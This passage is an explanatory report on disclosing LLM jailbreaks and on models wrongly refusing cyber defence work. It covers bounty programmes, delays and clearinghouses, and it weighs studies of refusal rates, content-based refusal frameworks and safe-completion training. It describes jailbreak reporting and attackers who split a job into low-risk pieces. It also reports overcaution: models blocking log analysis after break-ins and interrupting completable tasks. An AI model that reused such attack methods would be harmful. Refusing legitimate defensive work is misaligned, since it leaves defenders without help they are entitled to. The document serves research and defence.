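They want developers to make several changes now. Researchers could publish a high-level account of a jailbreak once it is fixed or after a set delay, though NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. Developers would publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year on a wide range of harms, and preferably have an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological programmes already run all year, so the larger gap is in other subjects.

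The most urgent change is probably to let researchers tell other developers about a jailbreak. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and a researcher reports it through one company's bounty, the NDA may prevent the researcher from warning the other two. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected organisation. The Fable 5 programme also allows this, but participants in Anthropic's biological bounty need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak to anyone else.

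A fixed delay stops a developer from postponing publication for ever by never finishing the fix. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a few standard periods used in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, then waits another 30 before publishing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, allows 120 days.

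A hosted model probably doesn't need the extra 30 days, since its users have nothing to install. If several developers' models share the weakness, though, the researcher should wait until all of them have fixed it or the delay has run out. A deadline would also put less pressure on a jailbroken model's developer than on a software maker, because missing it could embarrass the developer but wouldn't make the technique public.

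In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would work as follows:

1. It verifies researchers' identities and takes in their reports under the narrower NDA.
2. It grades each jailbreak against criteria that all the leading developers helped to write, and asks outside specialists to check the model's answers.
3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives the developers a limited period to fix the fault.
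4. It helps the researcher publish, pays a bounty from money the developers have contributed, and releases statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an earlier proposal for a similar "Disclosure Coordination Center", also based on the observation that flaws in one AI system often turn up in others.

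### Google's objection and the case for publishing more

Google does not believe a reward programme is the right format for problems with a model's output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A bounty works best for separate faults that engineers can fix one at a time. If countless wordings exploit the same weakness in a model's training, a company could pay for hundreds of them without removing the weakness.

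Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 gives this claim some support. Developers can apparently block a particular jailbreak quickly even when the general problem will take years. Google's objection is also about rewards. It could accept a detailed report, acknowledge it and tell the researcher when the jailbreak stops working, without paying anyone.

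Others want researchers to publish more than Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 defends releasing working demonstrations of software flaws. McKee argues that capable attackers will build their own attack whether or not a researcher publishes one. If the researcher stays silent, only the attackers understand the flaw, and security teams can't test whether their defences would detect it. AI can also help defenders by turning a published demonstration into detection rules within seconds.

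McKee acknowledges that in December 2025, attackers used a public demonstration of a flaw in React to target more than 50 organisations within hours. McKee also accepts that public code lets unskilled people carry out attacks they don't understand, and concludes that researchers should be disciplined about disclosure.

This argument is weaker for jailbreaks of hosted models. Thousands of companies can write a detection rule for a software flaw, but only the developer can retrain a hosted model or adjust its classifiers. The developer can receive the demonstration privately, so publishing it mostly helps attackers. McKee's argument is stronger where a company runs an open model on its own servers, because that company has to build and test its own filters.

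Wider disclosure is also better when a technique has already spread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and many jailbreakers post their findings on X. Once a working prompt is widely available, secrecy protects little, and developers of similar models need to hear about it quickly. Developers sorting through reports therefore need to know whether a technique is already public. Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC and Google's reward programme ask for this information.

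### How researchers justify publishing attack tools

Happe and Cito looked at how academics handle the same choice in 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems. The papers mentioned ethics for 13 of the prototypes. Ten papers released their full code, three released only example prompts, and three released neither, although two of those offered material on request.

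The most common argument for publication, made in 60% of the cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. In a fifth of the cases, the argument was that the prototype was not yet good enough for real attacks. Two papers cited the fact that attackers already use language models, and two cited transparency.

The papers gave defenders rather little to prepare with. Only three recommended ways to detect such attacks or built repair suggestions into their prototype. One paper argued that its tool could do only limited harm because it had a small set of exploits, but this fitted poorly with its finding that language models using the tool had completed multistage attacks in 5 of 10 test environments.

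Happe and Cito build such tools themselves, and some of their own papers are in the sample. They favour openness and would release a general tool, but they think someone who finds a flaw in a particular product should report it to the maker first. A jailbreak that works on a named model seems closer to a product flaw. The sample is small and deals with hacking tools, so it does not show how people who find jailbreaks make their decisions. Still, a paper justified by its value to defenders should include a control and a test that they can use. Its authors could also offer the code on request, provided they check who is asking.

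### FLARE-AI and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Today, a researcher who wants to warn every affected developer must find and fill in each one's form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The post, dated 1 July, announced FLARE-AI, free software for writing one report and sending it to many recipients.

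The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the software directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because merely possessing the material can be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in 6 to 30 fields, and the software produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests who should receive it. Reporters can change the list of recipients, or download the report and send it themselves.

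CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports go into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and publish a note about it.

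FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which is sensible because a collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would be such a target, since it would grade submissions and might host shared data for training classifiers. It would need strong security, and could reduce the risk by deleting the prompts once every affected developer had confirmed a fix.

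The software's main weakness for jailbreaks is that it sends the same report to everyone on the list, which may include both developers and public incident databases. A careful reporter would prepare two reports, one that gives developers and CERT/CC the prompts and one that tells the databases only the effect. At launch, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have tried it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

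Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

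That second request is reasonable because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the agreement works. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors, though confidential sharing would leave little evidence. Developers outside the Forum are also not part of the agreement. The same problem arose when Anthropic shared indicators of compromise only within private circles. CERT/CC is more likely to reach a small developer because it does not limit its warnings to members of an industry body.

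### One flaw described for four readers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes coding models write working exploits, which their safeguards should block. It works on hosted models from two developers. A web-hosting company offers its customers a coding assistant built on one of these models. The table shows what information about the jailbreak each recipient could get.

| Reader | What it receives | When | What it can do |
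|---|---|---|---|
| Both affected developers | The exact prompts and answers, the model versions, and how often the jailbreak worked | At once | Replay the prompts privately and expect a block, then run ordinary coding requests and count any new false alarms |
| Government | The effect, the severity rating and the affected models; its testing team also gets the prompts | At once | Reproduce the result, then repeat the test on the new safeguards |
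| The web-hosting company | The effect, the affected model, a temporary control and, later, the date of the fix | Before the fix if it can reduce the harm, otherwise with the fix | Limit the coding feature to verified customers, then try it from an unverified account and expect a refusal |
| The public | The effect, the affected models, the dates of the report and the fixes, and the control | After both fixes, or after the fixed delay | Compare how quickly developers respond |

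The web-hosting company receives only information that the public will eventually learn. A developer may have thousands of business customers, some of whom could be attackers, so it should assume that any notice to all of them will leak. Attackers can also learn from an early notice that such a jailbreak exists, even if the notice doesn't describe it. An early notice makes sense only when customers can do something useful before the fix. If the developer expects to block the jailbreak by the next morning, it can wait and send the notice then.

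A company that runs an affected open model on its own servers needs more detail, since no provider can update its copy. It might have to test its filter against the actual technique. CERT/CC or the model's developer could supply a private test set after verifying the company's identity and its reason for asking. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government already jointly vet every organisation that applies for the least restricted tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

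The government needs enough evidence to reproduce the flaw, because officials who have only a verbal account may overreact to it or ignore it. Most officials can decide what to do from the effect and the test results, so the prompts can stay with the testing team. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for independent testing, and join a vulnerability clearinghouse that an executive order had set up that month. Other developers may hesitate to volunteer the same information after the government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak, which is a reason to let researchers notify governments themselves.

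An attacker could combine the four versions, as with the release note and the test plan, so one person should read all of them before anyone sends them.

The first developer may fix its model in a week while the second has done nothing by the time the delay runs out. The researcher can then publish the effect of the jailbreak and name both companies, so the second company's customers learn that they are exposed and can restrict the coding feature or change supplier. The researcher keeps the prompts private because they still work on the second model.

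## When an AI assistant is asked to write the defensive guidance

Builders can now paste an entry from a threat catalogue into an AI assistant and ask for controls. This can fail in two ways. The assistant may supply operational detail the builder did not need, such as a sample attack at the top of a test plan. If the builder then saves the plan in a public code repository, anyone can copy the attack. Alternatively, the assistant may refuse the request, because a question about stopping an attack uses much the same language as one about carrying it out.

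Training a model to refuse more often will make it less likely to give out attack instructions but more likely to withhold guidance that defenders need. Reducing both failures requires a way to distinguish what a defender needs from what only an attacker needs.

### Refusals in a student cyber defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused to help people defending computer systems. The researchers, at Scale AI, collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the refusal rates may not hold for current models.

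The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The table shows how the refusal rate varied with the content of the request.

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| A security-sensitive word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, in requests with a sensitive word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

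The list of sensitive words had 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained one. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs.

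But the sensitive words explain only a small part of the problem. The percentages imply that about 5% of requests contained one of the 11 words, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved requests with none of them. Campbell and colleagues also trained software to predict refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when it used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning, but 0.57 when it used only the presence of sensitive words and statements of authorisation. The models seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning resembled that of harmful ones, so avoiding a few words would not have helped most of the students.

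Surprisingly, requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused more often. When the researchers removed such statements but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a statement of authorisation may mark a task as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. A model can't check the claim, so it could reasonably ignore it, but it has little reason to count it against the user. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study (Campbell, 2026), adds that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but that this advantage disappeared if the request also contained a sensitive word or a statement of authorisation.

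The reported refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a good analysis of a suspicious file might well contain. The error may therefore be larger for malware analysis than for other tasks, which would distort the comparison between them. Also, not every refusal was clearly a mistake. At least one student wanted an attack tool for training, and a developer could reasonably decide not to supply that to strangers.

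### Refusals by newer models

More recent evidence suggests that the problem continues but is concentrated in particular kinds of work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each under security policies of varying strictness. Safeguards flagged 98 attempts, all on 16 of the tasks, and ended 73 of them. Of these, 51 were failures on tasks that an agent could have completed. Claude Opus 5 was the largest source of such interruptions, declining on cybersecurity grounds and pointing users to Anthropic's verification programme. A builder can therefore learn very little from an average refusal rate, since most tasks may go smoothly while an important one fails repeatedly.

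The effect of claiming authorisation has also varied. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 runs of an attack task presented as authorised testing. None of its four models was among the three in the competition study.

The best-known recent case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis, which would normally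 have taken days, was finished in hours.

In the student competition, the models refused no requests about logs. But Hugging Face's logs were full of attack commands, so a model can refuse even a harmless-sounding task once the defender supplies the evidence. OpenCode, an open platform for AI coding, had the same problem after a break-in. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report, says that leading models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse when the team tried to upload possibly malicious code, and that OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI.

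Campbell had asked for something similar to this kind of special access, with authorisation built into the system as a signal rather than written in a prompt. OpenAI introduced two tiers of its Daybreak programme in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research.

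Approved users can still be refused. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol may decline some highly dual-use requests from users of Daybreak Blue. In InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security researchers complain that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal the next.

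### Judging a request by its technical content

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for safeguards to ignore what users say about themselves and consider only what they want done. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening words. Both involved copying files likely to contain passwords and then deleting the logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

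The framework rates each request on five parameters.

| Parameter | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none | Full or nearly full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Non-expert | Expert, with ten or more years' experience |
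| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected legitimate frequency | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare | Extremely common |

Technical complexity counts both for and against answering. An expert answer gives a novice attacker more help, but it also lets a small company do work it could not hire a specialist to do. The frequency of a request indicates how many honest users a refusal would affect. A rare request is slightly more suspicious than a common one, but Linder and colleagues caution that plenty of legitimate work, such as renewing a certificate, is rare too.

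They arrived at these parameters by looking for counterexamples. Security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests, rated them, and searched for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. Whenever they found such a pair, they refined the definitions or added a parameter.

The framework does not simply use MITRE ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of attack techniques, because the catalogue can group requests that carry different risks. For example, it counts making a program start automatically on Windows and doing the same on a particular network device as one technique. The framework rates the Windows request as lower risk, less complex and more common among honest users.

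### Two requests about one threat

Suppose a company has a help-desk assistant that can reset customers' passwords. A criminal would benefit if it sent someone else's reset link to an address the criminal controls. One user asks an AI assistant for a control that prevents this and a way to test it. Another asks for a working example of a conversation that gets a particular company's assistant to send the link to the wrong person. The ratings below are illustrative.

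| Parameter | Control and test | Working demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Meaningful: the main technical work of the attack |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium: criminals could take over many accounts |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner (about 3 to 10 years' experience) | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant: it works however the criminal words the request | Moderate: it confirms one weakness |
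| Expected legitimate frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The simplest of the example policies in the paper uses only two of the parameters:

1. Refuse if the offensive risk is above low.
2. Refuse if the defensive benefit is below moderate.
3. Otherwise, answer.

The request for a control and a test passes. The demonstration has enough defensive benefit to satisfy the second rule, but it fails the first because its risk is medium. Using the word "attack" or claiming to be a security tester would not change either result.

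Linder and colleagues say this policy is certainly too restrictive for general use. Their other two example policies use all five parameters, and under both the assistant would answer the request for the control. Only the more permissive policy would allow the demonstration. The framework shows where the policies differ, but each developer decides how much risk to accept.

It has two main limits, which Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges. The first is that people have to supply the ratings. Experts disagreed, for example, about whether one task needed a practitioner or only an apprentice with one to three years' experience. They found frequency especially subjective because each judged it by the companies where they had worked. The paper is also inconsistent about the Windows request. Its table rates the request's defensive benefit as negligible, but its text describes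 "meaningful defensive relevance". A developer would need software that assigns ratings automatically, and could train it on the combined ratings of several experts.

The framework's other limit is that it considers one request at a time. An attacker can divide a job into small pieces, each with a low rating, as GTG-1002 did with Claude Code. The same could happen with defensive guidance if a user gets the password-reset test, then asks for a more realistic version, then sample messages, and then messages suited to one company. A safeguard should therefore rate everything the conversation has provided so far, much as the leakage measure considers a new text together with everything already public.

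### Safe-completions

Refusing the request for a demonstration also leaves an honest tester with nothing. OpenAI's alternative is to train models to keep the answer safe, whatever the apparent purpose of the question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI first used for GPT-5. In an example from the paper, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

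Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which it consults a written safety policy and then chooses one of three responses. It can answer directly, give only general and non-operational guidance, or decline with a reason and a safer alternative. In the second, the model produces answers to many requests, and other models score each answer for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is:

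reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. A clear or severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets a score between 0 and 1. An answer can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful instead. The table applies the rule to the request for a working demonstration, using invented scores.

| Answer (invented scores) | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
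|---|---|---|---|
| The working conversation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The control and test, plus hints about what persuades assistants | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The control and test alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. It also makes a bare refusal a poor choice for the model whenever a safe and useful answer exists.

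OpenAI changed its safety policy to match. It used to judge requests by whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now judges them by whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user who openly states a harmful aim still gets a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers to dual-use requests more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not account for all of the gain. The researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one with the new training was safer on dual-use requests and slightly more helpful.

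People then judged answers to a separate sample of 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which people found this model's answer more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

When the new models failed, their answers tended to be less harmful. On biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the human ratings agree with the automatic ones, which makes the overall result more convincing.

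### General answers can still be unsafe

A newer benchmark casts doubt on the general answer, one of the three responses. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

The automatic grader judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The figure was only 19% when models first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely. A general answer can still name the weak point in a system or explain why an attack works, so being vague is a poor substitute for leaving out what would help an attacker. Vague answers are also less useful to defenders, who need an exact property and an exact test.

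The models were also inconsistent. The answers to all five wordings were safe for 53% of the dual-use requests and unsafe for 21%. For 25%, the result depended on the wording. Uppaal and colleagues also showed models the requests they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had included unsafe detail the first time. OpenAI's training seems to have taught its models to recognise when to limit an answer more reliably than it taught them how to limit one.

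These percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4 wrote the benchmark's requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested. On dual-use answers, the grader's harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while people differed from one another by 0.56. The gap between 58% and 19% is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the gap between 58% and 52% may not be.

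Current assistants combine this kind of training with separate classifiers, such as those that pass blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model. A builder may therefore get a careful partial answer, an answer from a weaker model, or an interrupted task. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own training remains, which would explain why it still refuses some requests.

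### What a good answer contains and leaves out

An assistant can respond to both requests about password resets in the same way, by giving the property, the control and the test:

- Property: a reset link goes only to an address that was already on the account when the conversation began.
- Control: the reset service accepts an account number from the assistant, looks up the address itself, and rejects any request that supplies one.
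- Test: create two dummy accounts. Send the service the first account's number with the second account's address, and expect a refusal. Then change the first account's address during a conversation and request a reset. Pass if the link goes to the old address, and if an ordinary reset also works.

The answer leaves out six types of detail:

- the wording of any message that persuades an assistant
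- the order in which a criminal would make requests
- the names of companies or products with the weakness
- code that sends or varies the attempts
- ways to avoid filters and monitoring
- the company's own alert thresholds

None of these would change the test's result, because the tester deals directly with the reset service. For someone who asked for the demonstration, the test is the kind of safer task that did best in Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark. It also shows whether the weakness exists, since a reset service that accepts the second address is vulnerable however a criminal might exploit it.

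Defenders sometimes need the actual attack. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent vulnerability may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. Anyone testing a classifier also needs actual attacks, and verified access is the right route for both groups.

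A company can test an assistant for both failures before relying on it. It might write 40 typical defensive requests in five wordings each and collect the 200 answers. One reviewer counts the refusals and the answers that lack a property, a control or a test. Another counts the answers that contain any of the six types of detail. People should do the counting, because phrase-matching worked so badly in the competition study. The company should also report results for each task, because a low average refusal rate could hide one task that the assistant always refuses. Some requests should include real log entries, because Hugging Face's difficulty began only when it submitted the evidence.

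### Whether refusals mainly cost defenders

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argued in August 2026 that refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders alone, because attackers can choose a model that does not refuse or strip the safety training from an open one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* lends this some support. It reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Talos advises companies to measure how often models refuse their requests and to have a fallback, such as software that automatically sends refused requests to a model on their own servers.

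The usual reply is that how much a less restricted model helps an attacker depends on what that model can do. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So attackers who avoid refusals by switching to an open model do lose some capability, contrary to what Talos says, but the loss is shrinking.

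Defenders who switch models to avoid refusals also lose capability. A practitioner at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. On short tasks, Opus 4.6 is roughly as capable as models that any attacker can download. Hugging Face also had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, which most companies do not. It still said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

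The size of the gap also depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits. At launch, Z.ai gave it only to selected security partners, so attackers could not simply download it.

A few months can matter a great deal for exploits, as the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Windows experiment suggests. Refusing to write exploits for unverified users therefore still hinders attackers, at least until open models catch up, and gives defenders time to install fixes. Refusing to explain how a reset service should check an address doesn't hinder attackers, because an older or open model can explain it just as well. Talos is right about requests of that kind, and refusing them harms only the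 defender.
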